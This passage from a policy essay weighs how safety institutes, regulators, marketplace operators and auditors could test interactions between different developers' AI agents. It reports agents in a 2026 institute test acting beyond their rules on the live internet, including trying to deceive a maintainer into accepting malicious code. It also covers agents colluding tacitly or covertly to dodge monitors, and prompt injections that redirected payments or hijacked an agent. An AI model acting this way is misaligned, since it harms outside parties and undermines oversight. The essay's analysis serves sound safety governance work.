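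If both developers have to agree to an assessment, either can block it. Eight developers form 28 pairs, and if two developers refused all assessments, 13 of those pairs could not be assessed. The developers that refuse may also be the ones with the most to hide.

The institute could avoid much of this by testing models that are already on the market. Anyone can buy access to two public models and let them negotiate, if the terms of service allow it. Vending-Bench Arena already works roughly this way. Most harm between agents would presumably happen among products in public use, so such tests could be valuable. Early access would then be an extra benefit, letting the institute find faults before customers depend on the agent.

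But the agent a company uses can differ from the public model. The institute's known agreements are with developers, and they do not give it deployers' settings or marketplaces' data. It could build a realistic marketplace, but it would have to guess the settings and the mix of agents.

The institute also has some incentive to go easy on companies. The British government wants investment and technology from the firms whose models the institute tests. For example, the government's memorandum with Google DeepMind promises British scientists priority access to the company's scientific models. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model also has a reason to keep criticism private. There is little sign so far that these incentives have softened the institute's findings. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested,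 and its chair sold his shares in Anthropic after joining.

A more likely problem is that the institute concentrates on the most serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. It would probably want to know whether agents from two developers could attack a network together. It has less reason to spend months on agents that quietly raise the price of server hardware, although that may be the more common harm.

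### The tests of July 2026

The institute's own testing shows the risk of leaving agents a route to the internet. In July 2026 it ran a test 122 times to compare two simulated networks on which agents attempt hacking challenges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

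The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Mistakes in some task instructions led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules, but other agents went beyond the rules even when their instructions were sound. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later found similar results with other companies' models, so replacing Mythos 5 would not remove the risk.

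The activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for this test, and it has since started to build some. The runs also had nothing like Lu's outer boundary around their internet access. The institute is now tightening its controls on internet access and planning an independent review by METR.

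The incident also included some unplanned cooperation. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files that it had left behind. The institute does not say whether those agents came from different developers. Runs that should have been separate influenced one another, so ten runs in 122 is not a failure rate that can be used in the 3/*n* rule. In a joint test, testers would have to wipe the environment between runs and check that nothing has survived elsewhere.

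It is unclear who would have paid compensation if the attack had succeeded. The institute had opened the internet connection and disabled the filters, but a company had built the model that carried out the attack. The incident report does not discuss compensation, and MPs list inadequate liability and redress among the gaps in British safeguards. The companies' promises would not compensate a victim. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would investigate with the institute and that OpenAI promised to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests.

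If a joint test of two developers' agents harmed outsiders, each developer could claim that the other's agent had provoked its own. One workable rule would be for the institute to compensate the victims first, then recover the money from a developer that had misdescribed its model or broken the terms of the test. Victims would not have to wait for an investigation into which agent provoked the other, but the institute would need government backing to cover the losses.

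### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has much of the legal authority that the British institute lacks. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the company that put the model on the market, usually its developer, to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also has some experience of testing agents, because its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations in the network's third exercise.

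These powers apply to one provider at a time. Nothing obvious stops the Commission from evaluating two companies' models in the same environment, but to order a change it would have to show that a particular provider had broken a rule or that its model posed a serious risk. It would struggle to show either in the case of the misread deadline, because both agents did what their makers intended and a late delivery of servers does not endanger Europe as a whole. A general-purpose model is also only part of an agent, so a power over the model's provider may not fix a problem caused by a deployer's instructions.

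Providers can also follow the Commission's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, welcomed it as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interactions. They say it makes providers responsible for mitigating those risks throughout a system's life. This gives a developer a reason to test how its model behaves with others, but not access to its rivals' agents. A company could test against copies of its own model instead, which would leave the joint evaluation gap largely unchanged.

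Reporting rules have a similar weakness. The Commission drafted guidelines on applying Article 73 of the Act, which covers reports of serious incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objected that the draft assumed a single system and a single event behind each incident. It gave the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Each station's owner could check their own software, find nothing broken and report nothing. Higher prices might not even count as a serious incident.

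They asked the Commission to recognise incidents that arise from interactions or build up over many events, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report them. Outside reports would help because someone who compares prices across a town can notice a pattern that no single owner sees. Their criticism of the draft guidelines would no longer apply if the final version made these changes. Even then, someone would have to work out which reports from different companies describe parts of the same event.

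### What an institute would still need

An institute could begin testing interactions between different developers' agents without a new law. It could ask every developer to accept the same clause on joint tests. The clause would cover which versions of the developer's agents the institute may test, which rivals' agents it may test them with, who sees the transcripts and what the institute may publish. Identical terms would reassure each company that its competitors were giving up as much as it was. The institute could also publish the names of the developers that had signed, which would put some pressure on the others.

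An institute would then need similar terms with deployers and marketplaces. Neither group has much reason to agree voluntarily, since a leak could harm a company far more than it would expect to benefit from a test.

The institute would also need more money and a broader remit for the tests, so that cyberattacks and biological weapons did not always take priority over ordinary commercial failures. It would need tight containment and a settled rule on compensation before the first test.

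Finally, somebody would have to act on the results. If the institute could order repairs, companies might become more guarded with it, and much of its value comes from engineers speaking openly to its staff. It is probably better for the institute to run the tests and for another body to compel participation and suspend unsafe agents. In Britain, that body could be the regulator MPs have proposed, but the government has not yet created it.

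## Operators of agent platforms

A marketplace's operator already has the data for a safety assessment and can suspend an unsafe agent, while an AI safety institute would have to ask others for both the data and the suspension. In the server purchase, the operator carries the offers between the two agents, knows which companies registered them and handles the dispute when the deal goes wrong. But it also earns money from the agents it would be assessing, and some operators sell agents of their own.

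### What operators can see

Several kinds of business operate platforms for agents, and each sees a different part of an interaction.

| Operator | Sees | Usually cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent marketplace | Offers, messages, sales, registered owners | Agents' reasoning and instructions, deals made elsewhere | A sale or an account |
| Cloud service that hosts agents | Its customers' settings, tool calls and logs, if its contracts allow it to look | The other side, when another company hosts it | The agent itself |
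| Payment network | Who paid whom, how much, and whether an agent made the payment | The negotiation, and often the goods | The payment |
| Social or messaging service | Posts, messages, votes, accounts | Who or what wrote a post, and what agents do after reading it | A post or an account |

A marketplace operator can observe a negotiation better than anyone else, but it sees only what the agents send. When a seller's agent raises its price, the operator cannot tell from the offer whether the seller's costs rose or the agent expected its rivals to raise their prices too. A cloud host may be able to tell, because it stores the agent's instructions and perhaps a record of its reasoning. Reid and colleagues mention Amazon Bedrock Agents and Microsoft Copilot Studio among the services companies use to obtain agents. If the buyer and the seller use the same host, that host has the records from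 both sides. But it may not be allowed to read them, and a seller would not want its host to know the lowest price it would accept.

Payment networks see less of each deal but can follow an agent from one marketplace to the next. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 with debit cards from Commonwealth Bank and credit cards from Westpac. The merchant and the banks on both sides can tell that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. A network could also enforce a limit that an agent had missed. If the company in the server purchase had put its corrected $10,000 limit on a card, the network would have declined the payment, although the company might still have had to get out of a contract.

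Any operator can lose sight of an agent that moves to another channel. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. A seller's agent could similarly suggest continuing a negotiation elsewhere, and the marketplace's operator would see only that the negotiation had stopped. Agents that meet on the open web never appear in an operator's records.

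### From admission to suspension

Before an agent makes its first trade, the company that wants to use it has to register it, and the operator can ask who owns it, who developed it and which version it runs. The operator can then test the agent with other agents in a copy of the marketplace, for example by changing a spending limit halfway through or delaying a reply. The operator is better placed than an institute to design this admission test because it knows from live traffic which agents meet and what they trade.

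The terms of participation set out what the agent's owner has to do after that. Reid and colleagues suggest that the terms define acceptable bargaining, require companies to report incidents to one another, and name an arbitrator. A marketplace can also impose a clearance period before each deal becomes final. If that period had been a day, someone at the buying company might have noticed that the server order was over the new limit before the supplier shipped anything.

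Once the agent is trading, the operator can monitor the whole population of agents, and live traffic replaces a lot of expensive testing. A marketplace with 100,000 negotiations a day completes the 3,000 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in about 43 minutes. Spread evenly over the 252 cross-developer pairs in the earlier example, the same traffic gives each pair 3,000 negotiations in about eight days. The operator pays little extra for this evidence, but real customers suffer the failures. The operator also has to recognise the failures, and although customers complain about late deliveries, they usually don't complain about a price that is 15% too high.

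Some failures develop faster than people can react. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, many consumers' agents look for the cheapest supplier of insurance or energy. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next supplier, which does the same. This happens even though every agent is doing its job. An operator could slow the cycle by delaying each switch or by limiting how many agents can switch in an hour.

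An operator can also suspend an agent without waiting for a court or a regulator, if the agent's owner agreed to this in the terms. But it may suspend the wrong agent, and the seller then loses sales for every hour that agent is offline. For circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues want operators to hide the trigger so that agents cannot learn to avoid it. Hiding the trigger makes technical sense, but a seller will struggle to appeal a suspension without knowing the rule behind it.

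### Watching for tacit collusion

High prices are the hardest case for an operator, and Reid and colleagues give an example. Several large businesses sell the same consumer goods in an online marketplace, each through a sales agent whose goal is to maximise its own profit margin. The marketplace's terms forbid price collusion, and nobody has told the agents to collude, but they gradually begin to do so by watching one another's prices.

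The example has two safeguards. First, each seller monitors its own agent's reasoning, and if the agent is counting on rivals to follow its price rises, the seller must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. The seller therefore has to give up a profitable agent because of evidence that nobody else has. If the seller misses that evidence, the second safeguard is the marketplace's circuit breaker, which trips when it detects matching price rises.

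Matching price rises are weak evidence of collusion on their own. Suppose five sellers all raise the price of a heater from $100 to $115 in the same week. They may be colluding, or the manufacturer may have just raised its wholesale price by $15. To tell the difference, the operator needs cost data that sellers would rather keep private. The operator could also hide rivals' prices from the agents in some randomly chosen product categories, an experiment no outsider could run. If prices then fell in those categories, the agents had probably been keeping them high by watching one another. The experiment would fail if the agents could get the prices some other way, such as by posing as shoppers.

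Agents can also collude openly, by discussing prices in messages that the operator can read, or covertly, through their choice of words or the timing of their bids. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid triggering the message monitor, because this would encourage them to find covert methods.

Suspending sellers is an awkward remedy for any of this. If the operator suspends all five heater sellers, customers have nobody to buy from. If it suspends two, the other three face less competition. The operator might do better to have people set the prices until the sellers have changed their agents.

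### Many agents, few owners

Population monitoring works only if the operator knows who owns each agent. The operator of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, knew very little about this. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of flaws it found there in early 2026, reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions more with a simple program, and people could post as agents because the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI. There may have been fewer than 17,000 people, since one person can open several accounts.

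If a marketplace also averaged 88 agents per owner, a limit of 10 offers a minute for each agent would let the average owner make 880 offers a minute, and an owner with one agent suspended could continue using the other 87. If one company posing as 88 sellers raised all their prices together, an operator monitoring prices would wrongly suspect collusion between competitors.

Reputation scores have the same weakness. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and has them recommend one another, so that a careful buyer's agent finds what looks like a popular and well-reviewed supplier. They propose tying every agent to a verified owner, which would let the operator discount recommendations from the same source. A common standard for agent identity would make that much easier.

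Even the posts on Moltbook were poor evidence of what the agents had done. Its founder said he had left all the coding to AI, and a faulty database setting let anyone read the agents' private messages and edit existing posts. Wiz reported the flaws and the site fixed them within a few hours, but until then an investigator could not have been sure which agent had written what. Moltbook is probably close to the worst case; a marketplace that handles money, for example, has stronger reasons to find out who its customers are.

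### Microsoft's simulated market

Microsoft, which also sells services for building and running agents, has built a simulated marketplace that an operator could use for tests. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents and businesses' agents interact through a central server. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The researchers invented customers and businesses in two trades, Mexican restaurants and contractors, and ran one market with 33 customers and 99 businesses and another with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

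Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as parking or live music. The agent's score for a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that finds it for $18 scores 22, while an agent that pays $18 to a restaurant without the required parking scores −18. The sum over all customers measures how well the market serves them.

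The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and open models from OpenAI and Alibaba. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. In the larger restaurant market, going from three search results to 100 reduced the customers' total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

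The models also chose whichever offer arrived first in 60–100% of cases and hardly ever chose the third, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. In such a market, a business gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its price. A developer that tested its shopping agent with one seller at a time would not detect this bias.

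An operator might be able to fix this without changing any agent, by holding the offers for a minute and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues found that small changes to a market's rules meaningfully changed the results. The operator's rules can therefore contribute to the failure, so an operator that assesses its marketplace is partly assessing its own work.

In another experiment, some businesses cheated by claiming fake awards, spreading rumours of food poisoning at their competitors, or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but the hidden commands often led agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating business.

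The software accepts agents of any design, but Bansal and colleagues do not report a market that mixed different developers' models, so their results are not yet evidence about cross-developer interactions. The agents also did not learn from earlier trades, so they could not gradually drift into tacit collusion. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at comparing offers. Microsoft could publish these results fairly easily because the restaurants are simulated. To publish the same finding about its own marketplace, an operator would have to tell its sellers that good prices were not winning them customers.

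### What an operator earns from a failure

A platform operator that earns a commission can profit from a failure it ought to report. In a hypothetical marketplace with a 10% commission, sellers sell 1,000 units a month at $100, so the operator earns $10,000. The sellers' agents then gradually begin to collude tacitly, which raises the price to $115 and reduces sales to 920 units. Total revenue rises to $105,800, and the operator's income rises by $580 to $10,580. The remaining customers pay $13,800 more than they would have at the old price.

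The operator earns more from the collusion as long as sales fall by less than about 13%, because 870 sales at $115 bring in roughly as much as 1,000 at $100. A flat fee of $10 per sale would give the operator a reason to stop the collusion, because its income would drop from $10,000 to $9,200 if sales fell from 1,000 to 920.

The operator also has a reputation to protect. If the high prices drive another 51 of the 920 sales to a rival marketplace, the $580 gain disappears. An operator that plans to be in business for decades might give up a little commission to keep its customers. But customers leave only if they notice the high prices and can find lower ones elsewhere, and they may not find any if the same sellers' agents also set the prices on the rival marketplace. Strict policing can also drive away sellers, and customers tend to go where the goods are.

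Operators have better incentives to assess failures that customers can see. If servers arrive late or an agent overspends, the buyer complains and the operator has to sort out the dispute. It is therefore reasonable to trust operators more to assess misread deadlines than high prices, which buyers may not notice.

### Shutting out a rival's agent

Some operators also build agents that compete with those on their platforms. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models, hosts agents for other companies and has launched protocols through which agents communicate and pay. An operator that competes on its own platform can read its rivals' messages, choose the questions in the admission test and decide which agents to admit, which no other participant can do. Reid and colleagues set this conflict of interest aside by treating a platform's own agent like any other participant.

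Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI start-up, is largely about which AI agents can use Amazon's store. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon, which launched AI agents of its own in 2025, told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025, saying that the assistant entered customers' accounts covertly and posed security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies may be right. Letting an operator decide alone is a problem because it can have commercial as well as security reasons to exclude an agent.

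A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the ban in August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) held that under the anti-hacking laws the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions and never contact Amazon's servers directly. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026), but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

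Retail Insight Network reports that the court confined its ruling to the facts presented so far and set no broader principles for AI agents. The case has gone back to the district court. Amazon has, for now, lost one legal means of keeping agents out, but the ruling does not order it to admit any. An operator can presumably still block the agents it recognises.

Amazon had trouble recognising Perplexity's Comet assistant. Comet could have identified itself to Amazon as an AI agent by sending a short piece of text called a user-agent string, but Perplexity decided against it. Judge Smith treated that decision as central to the dispute, because the string would have allowed Amazon to block the assistant.

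This is bad for safety assessment whichever company is right. If an agent looks like a human shopper, the operator cannot monitor it as an agent or trace a failure to it. But a developer has little reason to identify its agent to a competitor that will then block it. A possible bargain would require every agent to identify itself, and let an operator exclude an agent on safety grounds only if it fails a published test that the operator's own agents must also pass.

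### Making an operator's assessment credible

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls for industry-wide systems to report incidents and certify agents before deployment, and suggests building agents that monitor other agents. These measures would help, but a marketplace that ran them alone would still have a financial interest in its commission and its own products.

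An outside auditor could check for favouritism by putting the operator's agents and their rivals through the same admission test and comparing the scores with the operator's admission decisions. It would also compare the records of suspensions and failures to see whether the sellers that bring in the most commission get gentler treatment. The audit would offer little assurance if the operator could replace the auditor after a bad report.

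Researchers would need prices and sales over time, with names removed but each owner's agents grouped together. They could then look for collusion, which an operator that earns a commission has a reason to overlook. Operators will object that these records contain trade secrets. That is a fair concern about last week's prices but much less so about year-old prices, and collusion that lasts long enough to do serious harm should still be visible in old data.

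Researchers could also send test shoppers into a marketplace without the operator's permission. Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws might have made that legally risky. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject that reading. Even after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, an operator could still close a test shopper's account, so researchers would need permission that the operator cannot withdraw when it dislikes the findings.

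A legal duty to report collusion could make concealing it unprofitable for the operator. Suppose the operator in the commission example faced a $20,000 fine for concealment, with a one in ten chance each month of being caught. The expected cost of concealment would be $2,000 a month, against a gain of $580. But if the duty covered only collusion that an operator had detected, the cheapest response would be to stop looking for it. The law would also have to require monitoring, as it does for trading venues, and the reports would have to go to a body that can order the sellers to change their agents.

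## Standards bodies and certifying auditors

A marketplace that excludes a rival's agent for failing a safety test will be more credible if someone else wrote the test. In other industries, standards bodies get competing companies to agree on written requirements, and outside auditors then check products against them, a process called *conformity assessment*. A standards body earns no commission from sellers, although many of its committee members work for companies that sell agents. It has no access to agents in live use and cannot suspend them.

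### From draft to certificate

A standard could settle whether "deadline" means the delivery date or the dispatch date. A committee of companies, officials and independent experts would draft a definition and revise it until they reached consensus, which means that no important party is still pressing a serious objection, even if some members disagree. A large seller that prefers the dispatch date could therefore delay the standard for months.

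If the committee settles on the date of delivery, it then needs a test specification that sets out what a laboratory should run and what counts as a pass. The laboratory might send a seller's agent 300 orders, phrased in different ways and from several time zones, and pass the agent only if it records the right date every time. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 runs without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent misreads fewer than about 1% of such orders.

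An accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent and independent. The laboratory tests the agent, and a certifier issues a certificate for the version tested. The certificate has little effect unless someone requires it. A marketplace could admit only certified agents, or a government could refuse to buy any others. A law can also give a standard legal effect without making it compulsory. Under EU law, authorities presume that a product meets a legal requirement if it follows the harmonised standard for that requirement, written at the European Commission's request.

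A laboratory can test agents one at a time for misread deadlines, because the standard defines what a deadline means for both sides. But many failures depend on which agents are interacting, so a certificate covering them would also have to name the counterparties. In the earlier example with eight developers, every new release would leave 21 pairs without a certificate.

### What current standards work covers

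None of the main standards projects appears to have produced a test for agents from different developers, though several recognise that agents can fail through their interactions.

The American institute launched its agent standards project in February 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) offers "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization for AI agents", support for open protocols, and research on agent identity for "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions". It also includes plans for security evaluations to inform protocol designers and help customers compare products. The work on interactions is therefore mostly about identifying the other party, and the plan does not mention joint tests.

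In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, that writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The Commission asked it for standards on ten subjects, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity but not interaction between different providers' systems. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected in August 2025 that the committee would also write standards to replace the Code of Practice by 2027. Joint tests would fit better in those standards, since the Code already mentions the risks of interaction.

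Two protocols deal more directly with cross-developer interactions. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data, and Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which they use to find one another and exchange tasks. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now houses both, with MCP under its Agentic AI Foundation. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, on managing the risks of agents, counts both protocols as part of "the infrastructure layer on which cross-organisational agentic deployments will depend". However, correctly formatting A2A messages does not prevent an agent from bargaining deceptively.

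The protocols also open new routes for attack. In an analysis cited in the companion report, the Chinese company Tencent warns of hidden backdoors in MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools. Reid and colleagues want publishers to sign each release of a tool cryptographically, so that an agent can check where it came from. A signature does not show that the tool is safe. People may also be reading less of this code than they used to, since Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in a year.

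Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to the Singapore Consensus companion, the agency warns in the framework that coordination among agents can have unpredictable and cascading effects. It asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval" and to keep checking that a deployed system is not affected by "model drift or other changes in the environment". A new counterparty would be such a change, so a deployer that follows the framework has a reason to retest its agent when one appears. However, the framework does not give the deployer a right to see the counterparty's settings or logs.

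The companion report comes closest to assigning the work. "Multi-Agent Stability", one of its ten principles, means resilience against "interaction-level failure modes, which single-agent risk mitigations cannot fully capture". Under this principle, agent developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context, and should work out how errors could spread. Deployers should test for behaviour that arises when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. Everyone shares a duty of "testing across deployments that share models, tools, or infrastructure".

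Two companies' agents in one marketplace share infrastructure, so the shared duty arguably covers a cross-developer test. But the companion report doesn't say who would organise the test, pay for it or settle a dispute about the result. It also leaves out agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as built. This omission is a problem for assessing tacit collusion, where each seller's agent is maximising profit as its owner asked.

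A committee that wanted to write a joint test could at least cite earlier work that describes the risk. One example is the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. In China, the standards committee TC260 has described similar multi-agent threats, such as agents that deadlock or exhaust a shared resource, and is drafting a basic specification for agent safety.

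### Nobody issues trusted agent identities

A safety certificate is of little use to a counterparty that cannot tell whether the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. An issuer could solve this by verifying who owns an agent and signing a digital credential, which the agent would show to its counterparties. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for such credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. Commercial platforms can vouch for their own agents but have no incentive to vouch for agents they don't control, such as those people run on their own computers.

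Reid and colleagues compare this with the problem that Let's Encrypt solved for websites. Let's Encrypt is a free, automated service that issues the certificates used for encrypted web connections, and most of the web came to rely on services like it. No single party has the standing or the funding to build an equivalent for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to bring the parties together, and report that none has taken on the task.

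Issuing credentials to agents would also be harder than issuing them to websites. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. An issuer for agents would have to verify the person or company behind each one, or a single owner could still pose as many sellers. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer has no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems avoid this problem by making credentials expire quickly, which does not suit agents that run for a long time.

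Even with a perfect identity system, a buyer would know only whom to complain to. Web certificates have the same limit, because dishonest shops can get them as easily as honest ones.

No one has taken the lead on halting failures that spread across several platforms, either. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on a procedure, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted business to stop such a failure.

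### How makers of health software test together

Health software offers a working precedent for testing rivals' products together. A hospital may buy its scanners, patient records and image archive from different companies, and a scan filed under the wrong patient can do serious harm. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which societies of radiologists and health-information professionals set up in the late 1990s, publishes detailed instructions for using existing data standards in particular tasks. It also runs Connectathons, where competing companies spend about a week connecting their systems and testing them.

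The companies supply the systems and the engineers, and pay a fee to take part. Each company registers its system for particular roles, such as sending images or storing them, and runs it through scripted tests with a competitor's system in the opposite role. Neutral monitors inspect the logs and screens to decide whether each exchange worked. To pass, a system generally has to complete each required test with three different partners. When a test fails, the engineers can change the code on the spot and try again.

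IHE publishes only successful results, so a company risks little by attending. Companies also have a reason to attend, because hospitals can ask for a listed result when they buy. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which the fear of published failures breaks up a voluntary testing group. The disadvantage is that a hospital cannot tell whether a company missing from the list failed or did not attend.

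The three-partner rule also keeps the work manageable, since eight developers with three partners each would form 12 pairs instead of 28. Three partners are a reasonable sample for conventional software, which usually handles the same message the same way each time, but an agent may not. If an agent's chance of failure in each test is *p*, it passes three independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)³, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 63%. An agent that fails half of its negotiations would still pass all three tests one time in eight.

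A Connectathon for agents could be quite useful if it included many more runs per pair. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent would agree on an order, and a monitor would check that both recorded the same price, quantity and delivery date. The test script could also lower the buyer's spending limit halfway through, or cut the connection just before payment. These tests would catch a good share of the miscoordination failures, and developers would have some reason to attend because customers dislike agents that get orders wrong.

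But such tests check whether products work together, not whether their strategies cause harm. The five heater sellers' agents could follow one another's price rises and still pass, because each reads every message correctly and delivers on time. A test for collusion would have to simulate months of trading and then compare the agents' prices with the competitive price. Somebody would also have to decide whether a price 4% above the competitive one counts as a failure. That is a question of competition policy, on which engineers have no special authority.

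Incentives also differ. Both companies at a Connectathon want the exchange to succeed, but a seller in a negotiation may profit when the buyer's agent makes a mistake. The developer of the seller's agent therefore has a reason to bring a better-behaved agent to the test than the one its customers use.

### Private auditors under three new state laws

Companies that audit AI systems could apply a joint-test standard if one existed. Three American state laws signed in 2026 will shape the auditing business. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) reproduce the two Californian laws, signed in September. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the third, which Illinois adopted in July.

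| | SB 813, California | AB 1405, California | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates | State designation of expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" | A public register of AI auditors | A yearly outside audit of large developers |
| Timing | Criteria due by January 2028 | Register due by January 2029 | Audits begin in January 2028 |
| Binds | No developer or deployer has to hire an auditor | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million |
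| Subject of the audit | "an AI system or model" | One client's controls for "an AI system or model" | One developer's compliance with the act |

None of the three requires an audit of more than one developer at a time. The Illinois law is the strongest, because the developer has to hire an auditor and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. But the law covers catastrophes, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Overpriced servers would rarely qualify, since the loss is spread over many purchases. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

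Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one version would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two levels, one for meeting the law and one for substantially exceeding it. Legislators dropped both the presumption and the commission. In the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, which gives a developer much less reason to pay for one.

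SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors", and these groups could propose a joint test. The law's definition of AI is also broad enough that a marketplace full of agents might count as one system. If so, the marketplace's operator could hire a designated auditor to assess the whole market, and use its terms of participation to make sellers and buyers cooperate. That reading is untested, but relying on it is probably the easiest way to get a cross-developer audit under the present laws.

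Under AB 1405, an auditor must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". No such standards exist for joint tests, so each auditor would choose its own method. The auditor must also report any material gaps in the evidence it could obtain. An auditor that examined how a buying agent negotiates might therefore have to report that it never saw the sellers' agents. The report goes to the client, who is not required by the law to publish it.

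Companies will usually pay the auditors who assess them. SB 813 allows this as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the auditor's next contract might still depend on it. An auditor with ten equally large clients loses a tenth of its income if a bad report drives one away.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that audits are less truthful when firms choose and pay their own auditors, and that this can be fixed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants that normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.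 The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

An accreditation body or a marketplace could adopt the same arrangement for agents. It would also address the concern that the losing developer in a joint audit won't trust a verdict that the other developer paid for. Repeat checks would be less effective than in Gujarat, where a second visit could confirm a chimney reading, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether an agent bargained deceptively.

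### Speed, influence and enforcement

Formal standards take a long time to write. The International Organization for Standardization usually needs about three years from proposal to publication, and a developer that releases a new version every three months would release 12 in that time. The European AI standards missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

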